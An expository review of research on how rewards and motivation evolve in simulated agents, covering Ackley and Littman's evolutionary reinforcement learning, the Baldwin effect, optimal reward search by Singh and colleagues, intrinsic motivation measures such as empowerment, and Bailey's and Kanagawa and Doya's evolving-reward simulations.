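Agents see up to four cells in each of four directions, and carnivores see up to six. An agent's networks receive 24 numbers describing what is nearby, three describing its health, its energy and whether it is in a tree, and a constant. Each network has a single layer of connections, with 56 weights in the action network and 28 in the evaluation network. As in the original, nobody sets a fitness score. Ackley and Littman treated birth and death rates as results to observe, since they depend on what all the animals do.

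Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned outlived the others, and that learning alone did better than evolution alone. They published no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population and ended each trial when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials still going at step 2,000 |
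|---|---|---|
| Evolves and learns | 1,075 | 12% |
| Only learns | 1,015 | 9% |
| Does neither (fixed weights) | 905 | 3% |
| Moves at random | 864 | 3% |
| Only evolves | 837 | 2% |

As in the original result, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed by those that only learned, but evolution added only about 60 steps. More surprisingly, populations that only evolved died out sooner than agents moving at random. The short trials are probably part of the reason. Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million steps, and 2,000 may be too few for selection to do much more than pass on mutations. These figures are therefore weak evidence of what evolution can eventually produce.

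The learning-only result is also odd, because selection had not shaped the evaluation networks that these agents learned from. A trial lasts until the last agent dies, so a few agents that have useful evaluations by luck may be enough to prolong it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the agents' networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. With learning alone, these agents survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural agents with both learning and evolution. In trials of this length, how an agent represented its policy mattered more than whether it evolved.

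Individual success also doesn't guarantee that a population will last. According to *Out of Control*, Ackley edited the genes of some successful animals so that they could use resources their ancestors had missed. The edited animals did well individually, but their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

### From learned habit to instinct

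Ackley and Littman also studied one successful population in detail. They attributed its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction partly to an effect they called shielding.

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning can steer evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learn. Suppose an animal can open a certain nut only if ten inherited switches in its brain are all set correctly, and nine correct settings are no better than none. Only one random genome in 1,024 will have all ten right, and until one appears, selection has nothing to favour. The search becomes easier if some switches are left open for the animal to set by trial and error. An animal born with six correct switches and four open ones has only 16 combinations to try. An animal with seven correct and three open has 8, so it eats sooner and tends to leave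 more young. Over the generations, selection replaces open switches with correct ones, and a skill that every animal once had to learn becomes an instinct.

Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated the Baldwin effect in 1987 in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They found that in a difficult search, a single learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. Downing, in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, considers the effect useful for evolutionary computation, regardless of what biologists conclude about its importance in nature.

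In Ackley and Littman's world, animals also inherit the standard they learn by, so the order of events should leave a trace in the genes. Mutations build up quickly in a gene that doesn't affect survival and slowly in one that does, because animals with damaged copies die or leave fewer young. Early on, few animals approach plants by instinct, but those that evaluate plants as good can learn to. At this stage, selection should preserve the evaluation genes for plants while the action genes still vary widely. Once animals approach plants from birth, the action genes matter most. Animals then have less to learn from their evaluation of plants, and the genes behind it can begin to drift.

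### When good instincts protect a bad goal

This drift makes shielding possible. If an animal's instincts are good enough, selection no longer removes faults in the goal the animal learns from.

For example, a simulated animal might inherit weights that make it flee from a nearby predator with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise approach it. A mutation has damaged its evaluation network, which gives a score of 0.7 when a predator is near and 0.4 when none is. Each time the animal escapes, its score drops, so learning makes it less likely to flee the next time.

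The instinct survives this because the learning rule makes only small corrections to an action that was almost certain. Under the rule and learning rate in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, and with the predator input at its maximum of 1, the connection that produces fleeing changes by

0.05 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0005

The agents can rehearse a correction up to 20 times, which would bring the change to 0.01. If that connection alone produces the instinct, its starting weight is about 4.6, so after ten escapes the animal still flees about 99 times in 100. All its life it evaluates predators as good but almost never acts on this. It would learn far more from approaching a predator once by chance, because the rule makes its largest changes after unlikely actions. The protection therefore depends on the animal meeting few predators.

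At first, this animal leaves as many young as a neighbour with a sound evaluation, so the damaged gene can spread by chance. The gene becomes harmful if a later mutation weakens the instinct to flee. A young animal that flees only 60% of the time will soon learn to flee reliably if it evaluates predators as bad, but will learn to approach them if its evaluation is damaged.

Ackley and Littman's account of the extinction is based on a single population, so it shows that shielding can happen but not how often. Many simulations could not have revealed shielding through an extinction, because a population of fixed size cannot die out. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that related models often keep the population size fixed.

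### Evolving a motivation system

In Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network's inputs included the animal's health and energy, which determine which animals reproduce and which die. Evolution could therefore produce a fairly good goal by giving both inputs positive weights. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, asked whether a useful evaluation would evolve without inputs so closely tied to survival and reproduction.

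They use the term "motivation system" for whatever evaluates how an animal's actions affect its fitness, and they argue that part of this system has to be innate. An animal might learn what to value, but it would need another evaluation to guide that learning. If that evaluation were also learned, it would need yet another, and so on. At least one evaluation must therefore come from evolution, and selection has to shape it together with the behaviour it trains. Hinton and Nowlan's model avoided this problem because the experimenters decided when a learner had found the solution and should stop.

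Batali and Grundy used three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Every state adds 1, 0 or −1 to an agent's fitness. The agent receives the number of the current state as four binary digits but gets no information about which states are good. In count-flip, each action flips one of the digits, and states with exactly two 1s are best. In mod-inc, each action moves the agent forward by up to three states, and fitness repeats every three states. Small-world also uses short cycles, and every fourth state is good.

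They compared three ways of choosing an action. Direct agents have an action network trained by an evaluation network, much as in Ackley and Littman's design. Predicting agents estimate how favourably the evaluation network will score the result of each action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Modelling agents predict the next state itself, and the evaluation network scores that prediction. Each design had one version that learns and one that inherits all its weights. Populations had 60 agents, and fitness was an average over an agent's whole life, so time spent learning lowered an agent's fitness. The table gives the average fitness of direct agents after 200 generations, over ten runs. In one round of learning, an agent meets each state once.

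| World | Everything inherited | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. The modelling agents showed the same pattern when they had 500 rounds. The predicting agents gained nothing from learning in any world, and 500 rounds made them worse in count-flip and mod-inc.

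Batali and Grundy explain this as a division of labour. Agents inherit an evolved measure of which states are good, and have to learn only which actions lead to them. This helps if the two problems are easier to solve separately than together. That is the case in small-world, because states with similar binary numbers tend to have similar fitness and the consequences of actions are fairly regular, while choosing the right action is harder. In count-flip it is simpler to inherit the right action for each state. Batali and Grundy suggest that most earlier simulations of the Baldwin effect happened to use worlds in which the division helps.

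Small-world also produced the Baldwin effect. In one simulation, newborn predicting agents from generation 400 performed better than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

Another of their experiments is relevant to shielding, although they do not use the word. In it, predicting agents did not inherit their trained weights. Each agent started life with random weights and could do well only by learning. The agents' fitness fell sharply, but their evaluation networks became more accurate than those of agents with inherited instincts. With instincts and 100 rounds of learning, the correlation between evaluation and fitness had barely risen above zero in count-flip and mod-inc. We would expect this difference if good instincts weaken selection for accurate evaluation. But direct agents did not show the same rise in accuracy, so the effect depends on the agents' design.

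### Useful mistakes

Even the most successful evaluation networks were inaccurate, and some of their errors helped. One direct agent that evolved in small-world gave high scores to states 2, 10 and 14, all of which have a fitness of 0. This helped it in state 12, where no action leads to a good state and two of the four lead to state 13, where the agent loses a point. At birth, the agent chose one of those two actions. Because its evaluation network overrated state 14, it learned to go there instead and avoided the loss.

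The learning rule partly explains why this error was useful. It treated a score above 0.5 as success and anything else as failure, so no score could mark a state as merely acceptable. An evaluation that gave high scores only to the good states would have discouraged every action from state 12, including the harmless ones. Later researchers formalized the general point that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the fitness that the reward is meant to increase.

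The modelling agents also learned distorted models of the world, even though they trained directly on what happened after each action. One predicted that almost every action would lead to a state numbered 8 or higher. In small-world, states 8 apart have the same fitness, so this error let the agent treat 16 states as 8. Batali and Grundy trace such distortions to the early generations, when no evaluation network was accurate and an accurate model was therefore no advantage. The two networks then evolved to suit each other's errors. They note that Nolfi and Parisi, in simulations published in 1993, had also seen learned behaviour become innate, guided by evolved teaching signals that were unpredictable but useful.

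### Do evolved wants track fitness?

Some economists doubt that there is any general connection between how much an animal values something and how much that thing contributes to its fitness. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, attribute this view to Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, and to Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson. Korb and Brumley accept the view's starting point, which they call Gap Theory, but reject its conclusion.

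Gap Theory begins with an animal that could predict perfectly how many offspring each of its actions would bring. Such an animal would need only one want, for offspring, and a separate liking for food would add nothing. Real animals predict badly, and a liking for food can make up for an underestimate of what food is worth. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent chooses between action A, which leads to reproduction with probability p, and not doing A, which leads to it with probability q. The agent has only its own estimates, p′ and q′, along with an inherited utility y attached to A, and it chooses A if

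p′ − q′ + y > 0

Its choices will be best if y makes up the difference between the true advantage of A and the estimated one:

y = (p − q) − (p′ − q′)

Action A might succeed with probability 0.20 and the alternative with 0.15, while the agent estimates 0.12 and 0.15. A is then 0.05 better, but the agent thinks it is 0.03 worse, so the utility y attached to A should be 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The right utility depends on how wrong the agent is about A, so an action that matters a lot for fitness needs no utility if the agent already predicts its effects correctly. According to Korb and Brumley, the economists conclude from this that utility and fitness are unassociated.

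Korb and Brumley reply that the conclusion follows only if errors of prediction are unrelated to fitness, which nobody has shown. If animals cautiously estimate every effect as closer to zero than it is, they will underrate good actions and overrate bad ones. The corrections will then be positive for good actions and negative for bad ones, so utility will correlate with fitness. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human prediction, so purely random error is an unlikely assumption. Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings evolved before prediction because they take less computation. Animals guided by feelings alone would soon die out if they liked what harmed them. Korb and Brumley admit that this history is speculative.

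Their logical point is sound, but the simulations they offer in support of it are weaker evidence.

 

In these simulations, agents living on a grid chose between A and the alternative by the rule above, and passed on y to their offspring with small mutations. In one set of runs, the estimates stayed fixed and only utility evolved. Korb and Brumley measured the correlation between the agents' utilities and their numbers of offspring. It averaged −0.0125 when agents overestimated A, almost exactly zero when they were accurate, and 0.0120 when they underestimated A. The first and last correlations differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but each accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring.

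In the case with the positive correlation, the true probabilities were 0.20 and 0.15 and the estimates were 0.19 and 0.14, so the two errors cancel and the formula gives a utility of zero. A further problem with this case is that any y above −0.05 would have led to the same choice, so there would be little selection pressure for one such value over another.

In other runs, Korb and Brumley varied when prediction and utility began to evolve. When agents initially underestimated A and utility evolved from the start, the average utility of A reached 0.630 if prediction also evolved from the start, 0.838 if it began at step 150, and 0.876 if it never evolved. This fits the idea that utility compensates for prediction errors, and so rises less when predictions improve. But utility also reached 0.737 among agents whose predictions were accurate throughout, which had no errors to compensate for.

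The economists' claim is about whether fitter actions have higher utilities, but Korb and Brumley measured how the utility of a single action correlated with number of offspring across agents. Batali and Grundy's measurements are more relevant to that claim because they compare evaluation with fitness across all 16 states of a world. For direct agents with 100 rounds of learning, the correlation levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip, reached 0.4 in mod-inc and rose to just over 0.7 in small-world, where learning was most useful.

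## Why the best reward for a learner can differ from the fitness it serves

One of Batali and Grundy's simulated agents did better because its evaluation network overrated a state that added nothing to its fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked more generally which reward would lead a given learner to the highest fitness. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues defined this optimal reward more fully and searched for it in two simulated worlds.

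### A search over rewards

The definition has four parts:

- *Environments.* P is a probability distribution over the environments in which the agent might have to live.
- *The agent.* A is a learner with all its limits, such as what it can sense, what it remembers and how it learns. Only its reward is left open.
- *Possible rewards.* R is the set of reward functions this agent could use. Each turns features of what the agent has observed and done into a number.
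- *Fitness.* F takes the complete history h of one lifetime and returns a single score, such as the number of meals eaten.

With w standing for one environment and 𝔼 for an average, the optimal reward is

r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼 (w ∼ P) 𝔼 (h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩) [ F(h) ]

An agent lives in a randomly drawn environment while learning from a candidate reward r, and its whole life is scored with F. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score over many such lives.

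Finding the best reward involves two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent looks for behaviour that brings it more reward during its life. The outer search compares rewards by the fitness of the agents that learned from them, much as selection compared the inherited evaluation networks in Ackley and Littman's world. Singh and colleagues expected the reward to capture what all the environments have in common, and an agent's learning to capture what is particular to its own environment.

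R must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness increases. By definition, then, the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better and what it rewards.

### Opening boxes without food

The first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners and stay there for the agent's whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in that step or the food is lost. An open box has a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step, and the rest of the time it is hungry.

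The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of each of the two boxes (open, half-open or closed). They tested each function with the best learning and exploration rates they found for it, so that none ranked low just because of poor settings.

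In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The table lists the best rewards for the second condition.

| Agent's state | Best reward overall | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
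| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 more for a step in which a box is half-open than for any other step. Opening an empty box does not increase fitness, but agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives. By the time food appeared, they knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to learn all of this after the food appeared.

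The best reward also made agents run back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. Using both boxes yields more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box takes fewer. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to give this strategy an advantage, so the experiment shows that the best reward can differ from the fitness-based one, but not how often it does.

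A reward for an intermediate step can also be too large. Under some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open more often than under the best one, but they spent so much time opening boxes that they ate less. The 2009 paper measured this balance in a similar grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Outside a narrow range around that value, a thirst penalty worked no better than having no penalty.

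### Looking for worms without a memory

The second experiment of 2010 used a different kind of learner. The agent moves through a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. It can see the worm only when it is in the same cell. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

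This agent builds a model of the world from experience and plans with it at every step. But the model treats the agent's current observation as the complete state of the world, so it can't represent which places the agent has already searched. It predicts food wherever the agent has found food before.

Singh and colleagues considered rewards of the form

r = β_F × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

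where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is close to 1 for something the agent hasn't done for a long time and 0 for something it did one step ago. The results are averages over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
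| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based reward did far worse than no reward. An average of 1.1 suggests that most agents found one worm by chance and rarely found a second. Their model led them back to where they had last eaten, the one place the new worm cannot be. The best reward weights novelty much more heavily than food, which led agents to search the corridors systematically for their whole lives. It still needs the small term for food, because otherwise agents would have no reason to eat the worms they found.

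The novelty term also gives the planner information about the agent's past that the fitness-based reward doesn't. To calculate c, the agent has to record when it last did each thing, and the planner can use that record only through c. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this memory rather than from a better choice of what to reward. An agent with the fitness-based reward and the same record among its observations would have been a useful comparison. Even with the best reward, agents took about 24 steps per worm. Judging by the layout of the grid, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about nine.

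### Why a nearer target helps

In both worlds, the fitness-based reward fails because the agents are limited. The box agents don't live long enough to learn the best behaviour from meals alone, since they get a meal only after finding a box, opening it and eating immediately. The worm agents can't represent the facts they would need. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with a long enough life, a stable world and a suitable learning method would eventually learn the fittest behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward.

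Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an animal lives for 1,000 steps and can only get food by opening a box. Half of all animals are born near the box and half far from it. Three rewards are possible:

| Reward | Steps to learn (near, far) | Meals after learning | Meals in a lifetime (near, far) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For eating only | 400, 900 | One per 20 steps | 30, 5 | 17.5 |
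| For eating, and a little for opening | 100, 200 | One per 25 steps | 36, 32 | 34 |
| More for opening than for eating | 50, 100 | One per 100 steps | 9.5, 9 | 9.25 |

The middle reward is optimal here. With it, the animal wastes some time opening boxes but learns early enough to make up for it. If the animal lived for 100,000 steps, the reward for eating only would yield about 4,970 meals and the middle one about 3,990. The two yield the same number of meals over a life of 2,650 steps. So the best reward depends on the learner as well as on the world, and can't be worked out from the fitness function alone.

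Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it affects how the box agents explore. Their estimates of each action's value start near zero. If every hungry step brings a small negative reward, an action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries others. Agents that got zero reward for hungry steps weren't pushed to explore in this way and did much worse.

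Engineers often add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing the best policy. Their influence fades as the agent learns. In the boxes world, a shaping reward for opening boxes might fade before the food arrives. In the worm world, a shaping reward would not help at all, because the policy that looks best under the fitness-based reward and the faulty model leaves the agent stuck.

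### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, doing something for a particular outcome, from intrinsic motivation, doing it for its own sake. Standard examples of intrinsic motivation include monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward, and hungry rats that explored new places instead of eating. Most psychologists rejected an older theory that curiosity is a learned association with food and other basic rewards, partly because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such an association.

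Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that an animal's brain generates all of its reward signals, and that most of them depend on conditions both inside and outside the animal. The reward from food depends on how full the animal is, and the reward from curiosity depends on events in the world. They therefore reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside.

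Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in degree. We call a reward extrinsic if the activity it rewards contributes fairly directly to evolutionary success, and intrinsic if the connection is more remote. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict that success. The optimal rewards in their experiments favored eating as well as opening boxes or trying something new, and the same search selected them all because they increased fitness.

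This seems right, but Singh and colleagues give no measure of how direct a connection is, which makes their own labels hard to justify. In 2009 they called the reward for avoiding thirst extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, although drinking and opening a box both contribute to fitness only by making eating possible.

### Does evolution explain where preferences come from?

Singh and colleagues also say that the evolutionary view resolves the question of where both kinds of motivation ultimately come from. Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), object that it only moves the question back. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Theories of homeostasis derive the reward from setpoints and attribute those to evolution. But evolution needs things that already maintain and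 copy themselves, so it can't explain how the first of them arose.

To end this regress, Hamidi and Deacon turn to the physics of living things. They describe two chemical processes: one produces more of its own catalysts, and the other assembles a container. Alone, each would use up the conditions it depends on. When they are combined, the catalysts supply material for the container, which keeps them from drifting apart. The combination can repair itself after damage, so it can succeed or fail at persisting, whatever an observer thinks of it. Hamidi and Deacon regard this as the minimum for an agent with norms of its own. They admit that they have not shown how such a process could start an evolutionary process in a brain, and that it would not be enough for a theory of human agency.

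This is a fair criticism of the claim about ultimate sources. In the boxes and worm experiments, people chose meals as the measure of fitness, and a computer compared candidate rewards without simulating births or deaths. But the narrower result still holds, because it concerns which reward works best for a given fitness function.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that some goals can't be expressed as a single reward number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal must keep its risk of being caught below 10%, and that foraging in the open carries a risk of 20% and hiding carries none. Foraging every day breaks the limit, but foraging on four days in ten keeps the risk at 8%. The best policy therefore mixes the two. But when an agent maximises an average reward, some policy without randomness is always at least as good as any mixture. The optimal reward framework has the same limitation,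 because it ranks rewards by average fitness and can't include a separate limit on risk.

### Letting programs compete

Trying every candidate reward soon becomes impractical, because each added feature multiplies the number of candidates. Singh and colleagues' 54,000 rewards were only a coarse selection for a world with two boxes. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead searched with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by variation and selection. Each program was a reward function, and its score was the fitness of agents that learned from it in the world with food and water.

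With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved rewards did better than the best one from the 2009 search, because evolution could use any value, while the earlier search was limited to a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input produced slightly better rewards, though progress was slower for about the first ten generations. Niekum then added two or four inputs of random numbers, and progress slowed relatively little, so the evolved rewards apparently did not depend on them. These early results come from one small grid and a two-page paper, but they suggest that the search for rewards does not have to be exhaustive.

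### A universal reward written by hand

If curiosity or something like it is useful almost everywhere, an engineer might skip the search and write one reward for all worlds. Belikov's research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) examines the main candidates for such a reward and how they fail.

One of them is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next:

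𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits the action A reveals about the next state S′ when the agent starts from state s, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a cell where the four possible moves lead to four different cells, empowerment is 2 bits. Random outcomes don't add to empowerment, because the agent's action doesn't determine them. A reward for empowerment should therefore draw an agent towards places where it has many options and reliable control.

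A switch with many settings also provides many options and reliable control, so an agent that maximises empowerment may flip it for ever, or fill a notebook with random symbols. Two such agents can meet each other's objective by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each gets a predictable reply. Measuring empowerment one step at a time can also miss control that takes several steps. Belikov describes a world that shows a 1 after two moves if the moves differ and a 0 if they match. Neither move alone reveals anything about the outcome, but together they determine it, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over two moves.

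An agent rewarded for events it failed to predict will attend to a source of random noise indefinitely. An agent rewarded for how well the present state and action predict the next state may instead settle into a few states where everything is easy to predict. Belikov notes that such a measure can rise with exploration under the agent's current policy, yet fail to increase exploration when it is used as the reward.

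Belikov thinks an agent probably can't solve this problem by itself. People who love video games eventually stop playing because they need food and money. Belikov therefore proposes giving agents a limited energy supply. Every action would use some of it, and when it ran low, the agent's movements would become unreliable. The agent would then have less control over what happens, so its empowerment would fall. This would produce something like hunger, giving the agent a reason to recharge before returning to its switch, without any reward for food.

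The idea is plausible, but Belikov only proposes it as an experiment. It also leaves many choices to the designer, such as what uses energy and where to put the chargers. Hamidi and Deacon object more generally that curiosity and empowerment replace one human-designed objective with another. The worm experiment also suggests this, since novelty was the larger part of the best reward but would have been of little use without the term for food.

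### When the best reward keeps moving

Everything so far treats P, the distribution of environments, as fixed during the search, but P changes when agents evolve together, because each agent is part of the others' environment. If two agents shared the boxes world, running between the boxes would add less to each one's fitness once the other had learned to do it too. A change in one agent's reward could then change which reward is best for the other, and the search might never settle.

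Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, lets rewards change throughout a run instead of searching for a fixed one. His simulated world contains plants and a population of round creatures called Ents, which eat, mate, age and die. Ents get reward for food and offspring and for gaining any of four "currencies", and lose reward for pain. A coefficient sets the size of each kind of reward. Bailey's algorithm, RULE, changes all of these coefficients except the one for pain:

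1. An Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with figures for how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age.
2. It adds up the reward of each kind that it receives.
3. When it gives birth, the algorithm compares these totals with the expected figures for its age.
4. If the mother received more of some reward than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation for it. If she received less, both go down slightly.

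Unlike the animals in Ackley and Littman's world, Ents inherit something from their mothers' experience. The algorithm has no information about what is good for an Ent, so a mother that collected many coins passes on a larger reward for coins even if they did her no good. Differences in birth rates determine the direction in which rewards change, because Ents that waste their time have fewer offspring. All Ents share one policy that learns from everyone's rewards, so Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

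The main test uses coins, which are useless to the Ents. Bailey initially set the reward for picking one up at 0.3, the same coefficient as for food, and trained the Ents to collect them. Populations with a fixed policy survived when up to 30 coins dropped every ten seconds, and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10, reaching 107 coins after 10,000 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. In some populations, the Ents' bodies could also evolve.

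| What could change | Survived slower rise | Survived faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 80% of 10 | 83% of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 75% of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone delayed extinction but did not prevent it, because the Ents were learning to maximize a reward that was killing them. In the populations that survived with changing rewards, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. These Ents still picked up a coin if it was close by, but no longer neglected food or mates for it.

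In further runs without evolving bodies, Bailey made the coins helpful or harmful. When the coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the coefficient for coins rose to its maximum of 1, the coefficient for eating fell, and all 12 populations survived. When the coins were mildly poisonous and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations gave them up in time. None of the 12 populations facing a stronger poison and a faster increase survived. Bailey also tried Ents that had never seen a coin and started with almost no reward for one. They learned to collect helpful coins and kept ignoring useless ones.

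So evolving rewards can keep up with a changing world, but only if it changes slowly enough. When coins increased quickly, letting bodies evolve too made things worse. Bailey suggests that harmful mutations reduced the population before its rewards could adjust, which left more coins for each survivor and drew them further from food. These runs only partly test the problem of moving rewards, because Bailey raised the coin supply on a fixed schedule and the plants did not evolve. Rivals that adapt in response could be harder to keep up with.

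Bailey also warns against inferring an agent's purpose from its rewards. Suppose heavy eating helps a population because it starves a competing species and frees up space, a result the population could have achieved in another way. If the reward for eating rose to its maximum while all the others fell, an observer would conclude that food matters most for survival, though the advantage might lie in the effect on the competitor.

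In Bailey's evolving populations, bodily traits mutated at random, but the reward coefficients changed only through the mothers' experience. The experiments did not include a population whose coefficients also mutated at random. Such a population might also have lost its reward for coins, because collectors would still have had fewer young. It is therefore unclear how much the mothers' experience adds to what selection alone could do.

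## Rewards that evolve from birth and death alone

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a simulated world in which rewards change only by random mutation, not through a mother's experience as in Bailey's. Nobody scores the agents or picks which ones breed. Agents that find enough food tend to live longer and have more young.

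### Robots that exchanged genes

The simulation grew out of work with real robots. Kenji Doya's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan used a colony of small two-wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents. The robots recharged from battery packs and reproduced in software by exchanging "genes" over an infrared link, according to OIST's research page *Adaptive Systems Group*. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes some of them foraging for fresh batteries while another sat still. Doya called that one "lazy" because it spent no energy to get a reward.

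This approach is known as embodied evolution. Selection happens among the robots as they meet, copy genes and run out of power, with no central program ranking them. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, a review by Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), lists experiments of this kind. In the first, eight robots evolved to move towards light.

In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated Cyber Rodents in groups of four. A robot could have offspring only by exchanging genes with a partner face to face, and the chance that an exchange produced offspring rose with the robot's energy. Each robot learned to forage, wait and mate from scratch, while evolution tuned extra rewards that sped up this learning. The robots differed in what they did when they could see both an energy source and the back of a possible partner. "Foragers" always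 went for the energy, while "trackers" waited for the partner to turn round if they had enough energy.

After 1,000 generations, 33 of 70 populations were all foragers, 28 were all trackers, and 9 were mixed. Elfwing and Doya took both kinds from one mixed population and combined them in different proportions. The two kinds reproduced equally well when about a quarter of the population were foragers. Foragers did better when they were rare, because the trackers around them did the waiting. A colony without a fitness function may therefore never settle on a single way of ranking food against mates.

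In those robots, evolution tuned only a supplement to the reward. Kanagawa and Doya wanted the whole reward to evolve.

### Living on an energy budget

The basic world is a walled rectangle with up to 100 food items. Round agents move by pushing with the left and right sides of their bodies, sense what is in front of them, and eat food by touching it with their front. Each run starts with 50 agents, each with 20 units of energy, and the population grows to around 130 to 150 and stays there.

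One item of food supplies 1 unit of energy. Staying alive uses 0.001 units per step, and pushing adds 0.00002 times the size of the push, which can reach about 113. An item of food therefore lasts 1,000 steps for an agent at rest and about 300 for one pushing as hard as it can.

An agent's energy e and its age t in steps determine its chance of dying at each step:

h(t, e) = 0.01 / (1 + 50 exp(0.2e)) + 0.0000002 exp(0.000004t)

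The first term represents hunger and the second old age. The chance of having a child depends on energy alone:

b(e) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1e))

The preprint has 0.02 instead of 50 and omits the minus sign in the second formula. These look like mistakes, because with them a typical founder would die within a few hundred steps and well-fed agents would be less fertile. The formulas above fit the preprint's description and the lifetimes it reports.

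| Energy | Chance of dying of hunger, per step | Chance of having a child, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 273,000 | 1 in 2,800 |

On these figures, food helps an agent mainly by keeping it alive. An agent with 20 units is over 50 times less likely to die of hunger at any given step than one with none, but less than twice as likely to have a child. Ageing is slow by comparison, and about 7% of agents that never went hungry would live for a million steps.

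A child appears near its parent and takes 40% of the parent's energy. If the parent has 20 units, the child starts with 8, enough for 8,000 steps at rest or about 2,500 at full power. It also inherits the parent's reward, which has two parts:

r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of push)

A positive w_food makes eating rewarding. A negative w_act makes exertion unpleasant, like fatigue, and a positive one makes it rewarding in itself. Both weights start close to zero in the founders and stay the same throughout an agent's life. At birth, each changes by a random amount drawn from a Cauchy distribution, so half of the changes are smaller than 0.02 but about one in 80 is larger than 1. The weights are limited to between −10 and 10.

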